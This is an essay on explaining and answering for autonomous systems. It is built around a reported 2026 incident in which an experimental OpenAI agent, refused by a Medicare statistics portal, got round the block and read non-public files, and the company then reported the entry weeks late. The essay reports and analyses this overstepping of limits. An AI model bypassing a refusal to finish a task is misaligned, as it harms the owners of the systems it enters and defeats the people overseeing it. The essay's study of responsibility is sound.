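# Explaining and answering for what autonomous systems do: goals, execution and responsibility

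## Goals, execution, explanation and responsibility: the basic distinctions

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or software agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. When such a system does something surprising or harmful, people want to know why it did that and who must answer for it. Philosophers, engineers, accident investigators and lawyers all study these questions, but they sometimes use different words for the same things. An incident in Australia in June 2026 helps to clarify the terms. The damage was slight, but a senior executive crossed the Pacific to apologise, and people who agreed on most of the facts still disagreed about how to interpret them.

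### The Medicare portal incident

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also kept an ageing website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers could look up aggregate figures. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased experimental model. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the company had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the Medicare portal refused it access, the model found a way round the restriction and read files that the agency had not opened to the public.

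OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare web portal between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Most accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

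OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the Medicare entry. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July, the company began searching its old training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found the Medicare entry on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Its security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August, Australian time.

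A month later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September. OpenAI published an apology dated 28 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before the federal parliament's joint select committee on artificial intelligence.

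Neither of the two official inquiries has yet given the public an independent account of the agent's conduct. The committee was still taking evidence on 21 October, as Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relays the official release and the Guardian's coverage, reports that the government published 18 recommendations from its own rapid review on 10 November and accepted all of them, but withheld the findings and the report. The public therefore still depends largely on the company that built the agent for an account of what the agent did and why.

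### Goal and execution

The goal is the result that a person or organisation asks the system to bring about, with any limits they state. Execution covers the plans, steps and means that the system selects to pursue that goal. In the Medicare case, the goal was to obtain a spending figure. In executing it, the system first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then went to the Medicare portal and gained entry. Nobody asked for a break-in. OpenAI says that it did not intend one, and the government concedes this by calling the system "a rogue AI agent".

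In a human version of the story, an editor sends a reporter to find a figure, the archive clerk turns the reporter away, and the reporter comes back at night and climbs in through a window. The editor set the goal and the reporter chose the means. Most people would question the reporter first, then ask the editor what instructions she gave and whether she had reason to expect a break-in. If the reporter were a software agent, the questions for the editor would still apply, but it is far from clear that the agent could answer for anything.

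Kwon told the committee that the access was accidental. That may well be right about the company's intentions, but the entry was not an accident in the way that dropping a glass is, because it came after a refusal and served the task. A system can select a means that the goal setter (the person or organisation that gives the system its task) did not intend, and the word "accident" blurs the difference between what the goal setter intended and what the system selected.

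The entry was also outside the agent's scope of authority, meaning what it was permitted to do in pursuit of its goal. OpenAI accepted this in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Some limits on authority come from the goal setter, who may say "use published figures only". Others come from third parties. Only Services Australia could give permission to read its internal files, so OpenAI could not have authorised anyone to do so.

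Albanese took the portal's blocks as a clear statement of such a limit, and said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". A person would probably read them that way. It is less clear that software would, because much of an agent's legitimate work consists of trying a second route after the first returns an error, and a technical refusal can mean either "you may not" or "this does not work". Which of these the agent's processing registered, if either, is a question of fact. A system that never identified the prohibition has a different defect from one that identified it and carried on.

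### Cause, reason and justification

An explanation is an account of why something was done, in terms of its causes or the reasons that led to it. A cause is a condition that made a difference to whether the event happened. The entry had several causes: the portal was an old system with a weakness, the model ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, and the model had internet access. All of these can be true together, and a portal engineer and a safety researcher will each focus on a different one.

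A reason is a consideration that someone acts on. The reporter climbed through the window because the figure was inside and the deadline was close. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have reasons in that full sense. For most practical purposes, a thinner sense is enough, in which a reason is a consideration represented in the system's own processing that led it to select a particular step. In this sense, the agent's reason might have been that the missing figure lay behind the refusal, but the outcome doesn't show whether it was.

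A justification is an argument that what was done was right or acceptable. An explanation alone does not supply one, as Kwon's testimony shows. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that when asked why the company had waited to tell Australia, he said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he also said staff had thought of the matter as a technical one and had looked for technical people to contact. These reasons are quite believable, but he did not offer them as a justification; he called the response "not good enough". Listeners often hear any explanation as an attempt at justification, which gives people who have done something wrong a motive to explain as little as possible.

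Whether an explanation is good also depends on the comparison the questioner has in mind. A contrastive question has the form "why this and not that?", and philosophers call the alternative, stated or implied, the foil. If someone asks why the agent entered the portal rather than reporting that it could not find the figure, the answer has to address how the system handles refusals. If they ask why it entered this portal rather than some other government site, an engineer would talk about the portal's age and weakness. Albanese's complaint concerned the first contrast, so an answer about legacy software would not have addressed it.

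An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the behaviour. "The agent was determined to finish its task" sounds plausible, but so do several other explanations. To choose between them, an investigator needs at least the trace, which is the recorded sequence of what the system perceived, considered and did. OpenAI had the most to explain and also held most of the evidence. It discovered the Medicare entry only by going back over such records, and said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes of data. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

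Accounts by organisations need the same checking as accounts of machines. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to Anews' summary of the company's statement at the end of the month, the model had accessed material that included credentials. Further review may explain the change, but anyone who relied only on the first account would have been mistaken.

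### Answerability, blameworthiness and liability

"Responsible" can mean several things. Someone is answerable for conduct if they can properly be asked to give reasons for it to the people it affected. They are blameworthy if they deserve criticism for a fault such as intent, recklessness or negligence. They are liable if they have a legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment, which may arise without moral fault.

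Blame, legal liability and the duty to explain often occur separately. If a small boy puts a ball through a neighbour's window, the neighbour is right to expect his mother to come and explain, though she may have done nothing wrong. In many places the keeper of a dog that bites someone must pay for the injury even if he took every reasonable care. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend deserves blame but has no legal duty to pay compensation.

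OpenAI's position in Australia was closest to the mother's, except that the company was also partly to blame. Kwon answered for the company in public. How well that works depends on the questioners as well as the witness. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, complained in the Guardian that the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions, and Brookes describes the committee's deputy chair demanding to know why Walsh had not supplied some. There have been no legal consequences so far. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the police evidence it cites is narrower and leaves the legal question open. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

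It also matters which party is answering. The developer builds or trains the system, the deployer uses it in a particular setting, the goal setter gives it the task, and the affected person bears the consequences. Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot, a nurse sends it to the pharmacy, and it knocks over a visitor on the way. The manufacturer is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, the nurse is the goal setter, and the visitor is the affected person. Each of the first three can blame the other two. In the Medicare case OpenAI filled all three of those roles, which makes it simpler than most cases will be. The affected parties were Services Australia and, once the portal went offline, the researchers who relied on it.

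### Control and knowledge

The traditional account sets two conditions for blaming someone for what happened: they were not forced to act, and they did not act through ignorance. It goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which treats actions that fail either condition as involuntary.

The control condition requires that the person had enough influence over what happened to have prevented it or done otherwise. A driver who hits a parked car during the first seizure of her life fails this condition, so she is not to blame. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what would likely result. A host who serves walnut cake to a guest who never mentioned their walnut allergy fails this condition.

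Both excuses have limits. If a doctor had told the driver to stay off the road, her lack of control during the crash does not excuse her, because she had control when she picked up the keys. If the guest had mentioned the allergy the week before, the host should have remembered. Philosophers call it tracing when blame for a later event rests on an earlier choice at which both conditions held.

In the Medicare case, the conditions give different results for the entry and for the silence afterwards. By OpenAI's account, nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing when it entered. Any blame for the entry therefore has to trace back to the decision to run an experimental model on the open internet without the usual safeguards, and depends on what the staff should have foreseen. This may have been the first case of its kind, which counts in their favour, but even without having seen such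 a break-in, they could have expected that a system built to find its own way to an answer might use a method its makers would forbid. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Such an alarm was feasible by October, which suggests that some version of it was feasible in June, though hindsight makes the need for it look more obvious than it was.

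The silence is an easier case. OpenAI's security team knew about the entry by 12 August, and for four weeks nothing prevented it from writing to Canberra.

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to rule out ignorance as a future excuse, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun implies that people must check a system before they use it. Some philosophers doubt that this can always work. They argue that certain systems create a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible.

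Someone who has to answer for an event like this, or judge the answer, can start by settling who can demand an explanation and what it must contain, then when to give it and in what terms. Next they build the explanation and test whether it is true. Only then can they divide responsibility between the people who set the goal and the system that chose the means, even when no human chose the harmful act. In doing so, they need to allow for the ways people misplace blame on machines. The law adds its own requirements, and the evidence is still limited at several points.

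## Deciding who is owed an explanation, and what it must contain

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argued that people affected by an AI system have their own claim to an explanation. Discussions of explainable AI usually start instead from the people in charge of a system, who need to understand it to use it properly. On that view, the people affected get an explanation only if someone in charge sees a use in giving one.

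### The two ends of responsibility

Coeckelbergh begins with the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility. He assumes that no AI system can meet them, because it has neither free will nor awareness of what it is doing. Responsibility for its actions therefore stays with the people who develop and use it. He doesn't defend this assumption in the paper, and says he makes it to prepare for the rest of his argument.

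Aristotle's list of things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument he is using, an item that Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers often neglect. If a judge relies on software that scores the risk of reoffending but has no idea how it arrived at a score, then in a sense she doesn't know what she is doing when she passes sentence. She needs an explanation for her own sake, as the agent of responsibility (the one who acts).

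But the prisoner has a stake in the sentence too, and can rightfully ask why he got it. Coeckelbergh calls him the "patient" of responsibility, meaning the person to whom something is done. People are responsible *to* somebody as well as *for* something. So a judge who cannot explain the score fails both because she lacks knowledge she needs and because she has no explanation to give the man whose liberty is at stake.

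Coeckelbergh concludes that anything a system can output about its own workings is a means of helping one person answer another. The system only has to be transparent enough for that purpose. The people who run it have to be willing and able to work out what those affected will want to know, and he suggests that they ask them. They don't have to give a complete causal history, since people always select what to include when they explain things to each other. He also argues that where systems make decisions too fast for anyone to ask "why?" in time, as in high-frequency trading or some military systems, society should consider whether to automate to that degree at all.

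Coeckelbergh counts so many people as owed an explanation that it is hard to know whom to answer first. For an airliner on autopilot, he lists the passengers, their families and friends, the other staff on board and the airline's managers. By the end of the paper he includes everybody, because AI now affects everyone's life. Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, offers a rough ranking in which the person whose interests the action affected has the strongest claim. Others can also have a claim if there is a good reason for it, such as the need for nursing home residents to trust whoever looks after them.

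In the Medicare incident, this means Services Australia and the researchers who lost the portal are owed an explanation first. The Australian public comes next and has good reason to ask, because the same agency handles their Medicare claims. OpenAI did write to the agency first, though late.

A person can be owed an answer before anyone has established fault. Kropf imagines a robot that bumps into a nurse, Ben, who stumbles into a patient, Eva, who spills hot coffee and hurts herself. Eva didn't see the robot, so she can fairly ask Ben what he was doing, and his answer will probably clear him. She can't be expected to prove intent before asking, because she needs his answer to find out what he intended. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues that people can owe an answer for a harm even when they were clearly not at fault.

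### The person who acts on the output

A person often stands between a system and the people it affects, taking its recommendation and acting on it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that in many cases this person cannot be responsible for the decision without having the system's reasons.

In the main example used by Baum and colleagues, a personnel manager called Herbert uses a program that ranks job applicants. It ranks April, a Black woman, low because of her race and sex, and Herbert rejects her on its advice. The program is accredited, so his ignorance of its bias is not his fault. Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for an action under a particular description. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not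 responsible for the discrimination, and possibly nobody is. April would then be in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong when people built, bought and used the program that harmed her.

The program may have ranked April on her university, hobbies and postcode without ever using race directly. If Herbert learns this, he might recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and start checking how similar candidates fared. If he goes ahead without checking, he can no longer plead ignorance.

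In a second version of the story, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April among the best three, but the program has left her out of its top three. His reasons are good but not conclusive. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without knowing why the program left her out, he can't tell which, and whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues turn this into a dilemma in which the program adds nothing when it agrees with Herbert, and he cannot use it responsibly when it disagrees, which is the only time it could improve his judgement. The first claim is too strong, since agreement from a second reader has some value, but the second is harder to reject.

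On this account, Herbert needs the program's motivating reasons, which are the considerations that actually led to the output, whether or not they were good ones. Philosophers contrast these with normative reasons, the facts that do count for or against a choice. Baum and colleagues need only a thin sense of "reason", in which a program can have reasons without being aware of them. A useful explanation identifies the most relevant considerations, the role each one played and how much weight it had. Herbert can then see whether he differs from the program on a fact, such as how much relevant experience April has, or on how a fact should count.

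Some explanations leave that second kind of disagreement hidden. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and Herbert learns only that the program would have recommended April without the bribe. The program may have counted the bribe against her character, or it may have just disregarded the Yale degree. Herbert could accept one of these reasons and reject the other, but he doesn't know which one the program used.

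The argument is about systems that give advice, but an autonomous system acts without waiting for anyone to take its advice. Baum and colleagues would often keep a person in Herbert's position, though they allow exceptions where little is at stake, as with film recommendations, or where a driver would have no time to take over. Nobody was in that position with the Medicare agent. The same difficulty can still come up afterwards, when someone uses what the agent found. If the agent had brought back a spending figure from the closed files and an analyst had published it, she would have known what the figure measured, but not that the data had been taken without permission, unless the agent's output also included the source.

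### What people want to know

Making Systems Answer, a project at the University of Edinburgh, followed Coeckelbergh's recommendation and asked people what answers they need. Its researchers come from philosophy, law, cognitive science and computing. *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023) takes up his idea directly and describes a move from explainable systems towards dialogue with the people those systems affect. The project has since produced a handbook for organisations and a prototype dialogue tool, meant to help large organisations answer vulnerable people exposed to their systems.

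Two of its members, Louise Hatherall and Nayha Sethi, held four focus groups with members of the public and professionals about autonomous systems in health, finance and the public sector. They found that answerability helped in some contexts but not in all. To find a system trustworthy, people often needed answers about what it would do in future and how it had come to reflect the organisation's values. Most technical work on explanation tries instead to explain past events. Members of the public and professionals also differed over what counted as harm, and there was much confusion about what British regulators expect.

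Four groups are enough to reveal questions that designers have missed, but too few to show how common any view is. The disagreement about harm probably matters most in practice, because an organisation's judgement of who was harmed determines who hears from it. OpenAI's delay is consistent with this, since its staff had taken the Medicare entry for a technical matter.

### Five askers

*Regulation of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Hatherall, 2024) treats an autonomous system as an assemblage of people, software and hardware. This helps in deciding who should answer, because different askers need different parts of the assemblage. The table lists five askers. The same person can appear in more than one row, as in June, when OpenAI's staff were both the surprised users and the goal setter.

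| Who asks | The question | What answers it | Who can supply it | In the Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised user | Why did it do that, and not what I expected? | The step it took, the alternative, and the consideration that decided between them | The system, if its account is faithful | Staff would ask why the agent did not stop and report that it could not get the figure |
| Harmed person | Why did you let this happen to me, and what will you do about it? | The events; a justification, or an admission that there is none; an apology; repair | The system for the events, people for the rest | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September; its public apology came 18 days later |
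| Goal setter | Did it keep to what I asked and the limits I set, and what should I change? | The task and limits as the system processed them, and the means it selected | The system, with engineers to interpret the record | OpenAI needs to know whether the agent registered the refusal as a prohibition or as an error |
| Investigator | What happened, in what order, and what would have prevented it? | The trace, the settings and safeguards, and the human decisions before and after | The system's records for the run, people for the decisions around it | The trace could show how the agent got in; only staff can explain the four weeks of silence after 12 August |
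| Public | Could it happen again, and who is in charge? | Commitments about future conduct, and a person or body that will keep them | People | The government published 18 recommendations but withheld the findings, so the public got the remedy without the diagnosis |

The system's part of the explanation consists of events, alternatives and operative reasons (motivating reasons in the thin sense that Baum and colleagues use). In the Medicare case, these would be the agent's requests, the other courses of action it generated and dropped, and whatever led it to choose to bypass the block. These are all facts about the run that an investigator with the trace can check.

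The remaining items are commonly thought to need a person. A program can write a justification, but Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that anyone should leave the job to it, because no collection of facts settles which ethical principle should come first. Acknowledgement means owning up to a wrong, and April would get little from a ranking program that did so. An assurance depends on the power to keep it, and if a model generates a promise to respect refusals, its developer can retrain or replace it the following month. Redress takes money or authority, which a model does not have.

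### The case for asking the robot

Kropf thinks this division of the work underestimates the machine. He imagines Carry, who lives in a nursing home, amusing a discussion group with stories that another resident, Tom, had told her in confidence. Tom feels betrayed and can demand an explanation from her. The next day, the robot that moderates the group does much the same thing. Kropf argues that because Tom's interests have suffered in the same way, Tom is as entitled to demand an explanation from the robot as from Carry.

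Kropf responds to the objection that a robot has no reasons to give by saying that the test is whether it makes sense to ask why the robot did what it did. A care robot selects between actions using programmed priorities and learned patterns. These function partly as a person's reasons do, since they guide the action and separate one option from another, and the robot can output an account of them. Sending Tom straight to the designers would leave out what the robot itself contributed that day.

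He does not claim that the robot deserves blame, since it feels no remorse and cannot meaningfully accept a sanction. He also concedes that its answer can be sincere only in a minimal sense, if its output reliably matches the process behind its action. Fuller sincerity would require reflection and moral commitment, which current systems lack, so a robot that displays "I'm sorry Tom" does not feel sorry. Gogoshin (2021) goes further in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, arguing that a robot that reliably follows moral rules could count as responsible enough to belong to the moral community.

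Kropf's concession weakens his argument more than he admits. Tom may want to know why the robot picked that story, and the robot might be able to satisfy his curiosity. But he mainly wants somebody to recognise the betrayal and make sure it doesn't happen again, and he needs the manager of the home for both. Somebody also has to test for sincerity, even the minimal kind. Kropf does show that it is reasonable to question the machine as well, but the danger is that its answer becomes the only one offered. *Why care resists coding* (2026) warns that combining AI with human carers can fragment responsibility unless the people who organise the work keep a human clearly answerable. If OpenAI had sent Services Australia an apology written by the agent, it would probably have made matters worse.

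### Whether reliability is enough

People take paracetamol without knowing how it relieves pain, and scientists don't fully know either. Babic and colleagues use this example to argue that trust does not require understanding and can rest on clinical trials, a regulator's good reputation and a doctor's advice. Understanding can even destroy trust. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donor organs that lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody who saw how it worked would trust it. One might conclude that explanations are not essential once a system has proved reliable.

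This is a good argument for someone deciding whether to rely on a system. A passenger, for example, doesn't need to understand how the brakes work. The argument is weaker for someone in Herbert's position. Baum and colleagues grant that he can sometimes use track records to decide whose judgement to prefer, but his record and the program's may be equally good. In hiring, it is also hard to establish a record, because it is difficult to know if the best applicant got the job. They add that even a thoroughly tested system can go wrong when the features of a situation combine in an unusual way.

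A person harmed by an autonomous system wants to know what happened on the occasion when it failed, and a low failure rate does not explain that. Similarly, a patient made ill by paracetamol wants to know what dose the nurse gave her, and citing the drug's trial results would not answer her question. In the Medicare case, nobody could appeal to the model's reliability anyway, because it was experimental and had no track record.

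### Whether justification matters more

Babic and colleagues mainly argue that people who demand explanations of AI are often demanding the wrong thing. They start with LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that explain a decision after it is made by fitting a simpler model to the complicated one. Suppose that a bank's system refuses Steve a loan. LIME builds a simple formula that gives the same result in his case, and the bank can then tell him that a higher income would have changed the outcome. But a formula fitted to another applicant, Stacey, would give the same factors different weights, because each formula approximates the system only near one applicant's case. Steve has therefore received a rationalisation that he believes is the real reason.

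They want the bank to give him normative reasons instead, and defend the decision on its merits. Their model is the appeal court. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, and does not try to discover what the trial judge was thinking.

Babic and colleagues apply this to a queue for kidneys. A program puts 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. An account of the program's internal weights would be of little use to the Black patient in 57th place. He wants to know whether anyone can defend the result. Apparently nobody can, though Babic and colleagues consider whether the same order might be defensible if a lottery had happened to produce it. They think justification is most important where a decision distributes something scarce or has severe consequences,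 because it gives others something to challenge, prompts society to reflect, and shows respect to the person who lost out. They would not expect a justification for every trade an algorithm makes, and for cases in between they suggest giving one on request. This is a moral claim, and whether any statute gives the patient a right to reasons is a separate question.

They are right about the kidney queue, but their case is weaker elsewhere, as one of their own examples shows. A child throws a rock at a window, and when his parent asks for an explanation, he starts describing how he moved his left arm. The parent stops him because she wants to know why he thought it was acceptable. But a description of arm movements is not a motivating reason. That reason might be that a friend dared him, and most parents would want to hear that too, if only so they could talk to the friend.

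Some wrongs also depend on the reason that actually produced a decision. An employer may be able to defend April's rejection on her record, but if her race actually caused it, she has still suffered discrimination. Babic and colleagues similarly accept that evidence that a trial judge took a bribe would matter to an appeal court, however sound the written opinion. Their disagreement with Baum and colleagues, who regard LIME as a useful starting point for finding a system's reasons, is harder to settle. Both may be right, because a rough approximation can alert Herbert to a suspicious postcode and still be a poor explanation to give Steve of why he was refused.

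In the Medicare case, the question of justification was settled quickly because OpenAI accepted that the access was unauthorised and that its response had not been good enough. It is still unclear whether the agent identified the portal's refusal as a prohibition, and no justification can settle that. Engineers have to teach the agent to recognise a prohibition if it did not, or find out why it carried on if it did.

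## Deciding when to explain and in what terms

A robot has to explain some of what it does so that people aren't left guessing, but it would be tiresome to live with if it explained every step. Whoever designs it, or answers for it later, has to choose which behaviour to explain and whether to explain it in terms of the robot's goals and beliefs or its sensors and code. Psychologists had studied how people make both choices when they explain each other's behaviour well before household robots arrived.

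### What people wonder about

People leave most behaviour unexplained. In *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, Malle (1997) says that people wonder why something happened only if they are aware of it, do not already understand it, and care about understanding it. He and Joshua Knobe looked for moments of wondering why in students' records of their daily thoughts and in three twentieth-century novels. When people wondered about someone else's behaviour, it was intentional 67% of the time. When they wondered about their own, it was unintentional 73% of the time. For example, a woman who slams a door knows why she did it but may wonder why she has been so irritable all week, while her husband wonders why she slammed the door.

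People adjust their explanations to what the listener wants to know. In remembered explanations and recorded conversations, 62% of the behaviour people explained to someone else was intentional, so they were mostly answering the listener's question rather than their own. An organisation has to make the same adjustment when it explains its system. Its engineers will probably want to know what malfunctioned, but outsiders will ask about what the system appeared to choose, as Albanese did about the Medicare entry.

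Malle's condition of awareness also affects when to explain. Services Australia asked OpenAI nothing for nearly twelve weeks after the entry because it did not know there was anything to ask about. Explaining only on request works for a robot that behaves oddly in front of its owner, but when the people affected cannot see the harm, somebody has to tell them about it before they can want an explanation.

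### Reasons and causes

People explain intentional behaviour with reasons, mostly beliefs and desires, and unintentional behaviour with causes. Malle asked one group of students to judge how intentional 20 behaviours were, and another group to explain them. The more intentional the first group judged a behaviour to be, the more likely the second group was to explain it with reasons rather than causes, with a correlation of 0.93.

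The terms of an explanation also affect how people judge the behaviour. Malle took two ambiguous sentences, such as "Anne drove above the speed limit", and attached either a reason or a cause. People thought the behaviour was intentional when they read a reason and unintentional when they read a cause. If OpenAI says its agent was trying to get the figure, listeners will tend to think it broke in on purpose. If the company says a safeguard was missing, they will tend to think of a malfunction. Both statements can be true, so a fair account probably needs both.

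Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied these ideas to robots. According to Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they argue that people give artificial agents human traits and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for each other. De Graaf and Malle later analysed how people explain what robots do. Thellman and de Graaf summarise this and related work in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, and write that people spontaneously use the same tools for robots as for humans. They recommend that robots explain their intentional actions by reasons and their accidents by causes, which requires a robot to be able to tell the two apart.

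Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested whether a robot's looks affect the explanations people expect for its actions. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one household robot: a Toyota machine with a gripper arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each person wrote the explanations they would expect for ten actions. For all three robots, most answers implied that the robot had some mental capacity, and such answers were more common the more human the robot looked. People often mentioned perceiving, wanting and thinking, but rarely feelings or a choice between alternatives.

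The word "most" depends partly on how Kopecka and Such sorted the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as a mental explanation because the robot must have perceived the fridge. A shopkeeper could say much the same about an automatic reordering system without thinking it had a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that few studies of human-robot interaction have explicitly examined whether people believe that robots have minds. People may talk about a robot's beliefs and desires just because that is the easiest way to describe a complicated machine.

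Even so, explaining a robot's behaviour in terms of its beliefs can mislead. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tries to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot looks away. 19% explained what Pepper did next by saying that it believed it was being deceived. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have such beliefs about people's minds. Those who attributed this belief to Pepper were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a negotiation task. So a designer who lets a robot say "I thought the ball was there" may also need to make clear what kinds of beliefs it cannot have.

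### Surprise in the kitchen

People probably want an explanation most when a robot surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, tested this with 33 volunteers from universities, most of them aged 25 to 34. The volunteers saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read about household tasks during which the robot did something unexpected. In one, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, where the cups are, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it.

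For each task, the volunteers rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each person could do between three and six tasks, and the analysis covers 120 responses. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.93 to 5.62. Wang and colleagues say that this makes people more than three times as likely to want one, which confuses odds with probabilities. If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next level up. The interval is probably too narrow, because the same people answered several times and the reported model has no term for that.

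The volunteers then rated the usefulness of six explanations of each surprising action, again from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating for each type of explanation, with illustrative wordings for the dishwasher case.

| What the explanation contains | How it might sound | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | "The dishwasher is closed, so I need to open it before I bring the cups." | 4.38 |
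| The same factors plus a redundant action | "The dishwasher is closed, so I need to open it, and then I will go to the table." | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cups are on the table, and I cannot open the door with my hands full." | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | "I will open the dishwasher, go to the table, pick up the cups and load them." | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | "I am putting the cups in the dishwasher." | 1.59 |
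| The action itself | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |

The low scores of the bottom two are unsurprising, since the user had just watched the robot go to the dishwasher and had set the goal herself a moment earlier. Malle's account of reasons helps to explain the top score. Observers can usually guess what somebody wants from what they do, but often only that person knows which circumstances they noticed and which alternatives they considered. In this case, the user had overlooked the closed door.

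OpenAI's critics are in a similar position. They already know the agent's goal, so they learn about as much from "it was trying to complete its task" as from the fifth row of the table.

### A rule for noticing surprise

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a program for robots with a belief-desire-intention design. Such a robot stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires (here the same as its goals) and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. To estimate what will surprise the user, it also keeps, for each action *a*, a set N(a) of the actions the user expects to follow it. If the robot is about to follow *a* with *b*, and *b* is not in N(a), it explains *b* and adds it to N(a).

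Suppose the robot has just turned towards the table, and the only action in the set for that step is "go to the table". Its next planned action is "go to the dishwasher", which isn't in the set, so the robot explains the action and adds it to the set. The next time it makes the same detour, it doesn't explain. The robot also doesn't need to explain opening the dishwasher after going to it if the designer entered those two actions as a familiar pair from the start.

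To decide what to say, the robot collects the conditions that led it to adopt its current plan, including that the door is closed. It then finds the next action that will change one of those conditions, in this case opening the door. It reports the conditions and its actions up to that point, and leaves out the later trip to the table.

The rule is simple enough for a robot to apply while it works, but it is a crude model of a person. Someone may forget an explanation they have heard only once, and the set of explained action pairs ignores circumstances. If the robot goes to the dishwasher next week when the door is already open, the user may be just as puzzled as before, but the robot will say nothing because it has already explained that pair. Wang and colleagues have run the program only in a simulated household, and have not yet tried it with users and a real robot.

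They do allow for a separate set for each user, since the person who ordered the kitchen cleaned will expect things that her flatmate does not. This might matter even more for software agents. Trying another route after a refusal is an everyday pair of actions to an engineer, so a rule built on her expectations would have produced no explanation when the Medicare agent did it. The portal's owners, however, would have found the second action very surprising.

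In Wang and colleagues' design, the explanation comes before the surprising action, so the user has a chance to stop it. If the Medicare agent had announced that it was about to try to get round the refusal, and someone had been reading, OpenAI could have prevented the entry instead of explaining it. But people stop reading announcements if they are constant. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that compared explaining always, on request and never in a virtual search-and-rescue task. It found that well-timed explanations improved the team's performance.

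### Purpose on the road

An experiment on driving suggests that people do care about a system's purpose, even though goals scored low in the kitchen. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above and wrote about what a blue car did. In one animation, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians at a crossing.

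The writers answered several prompts about each scene. To elicit explanations by purpose, one prompt had them say why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal. For explanations by mechanism, they described how the scene had influenced the car. For counterfactual explanations, they suggested changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. A separate group of 382 people then rated 986 of the answers for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. Each person rated 13 answers about one scene.

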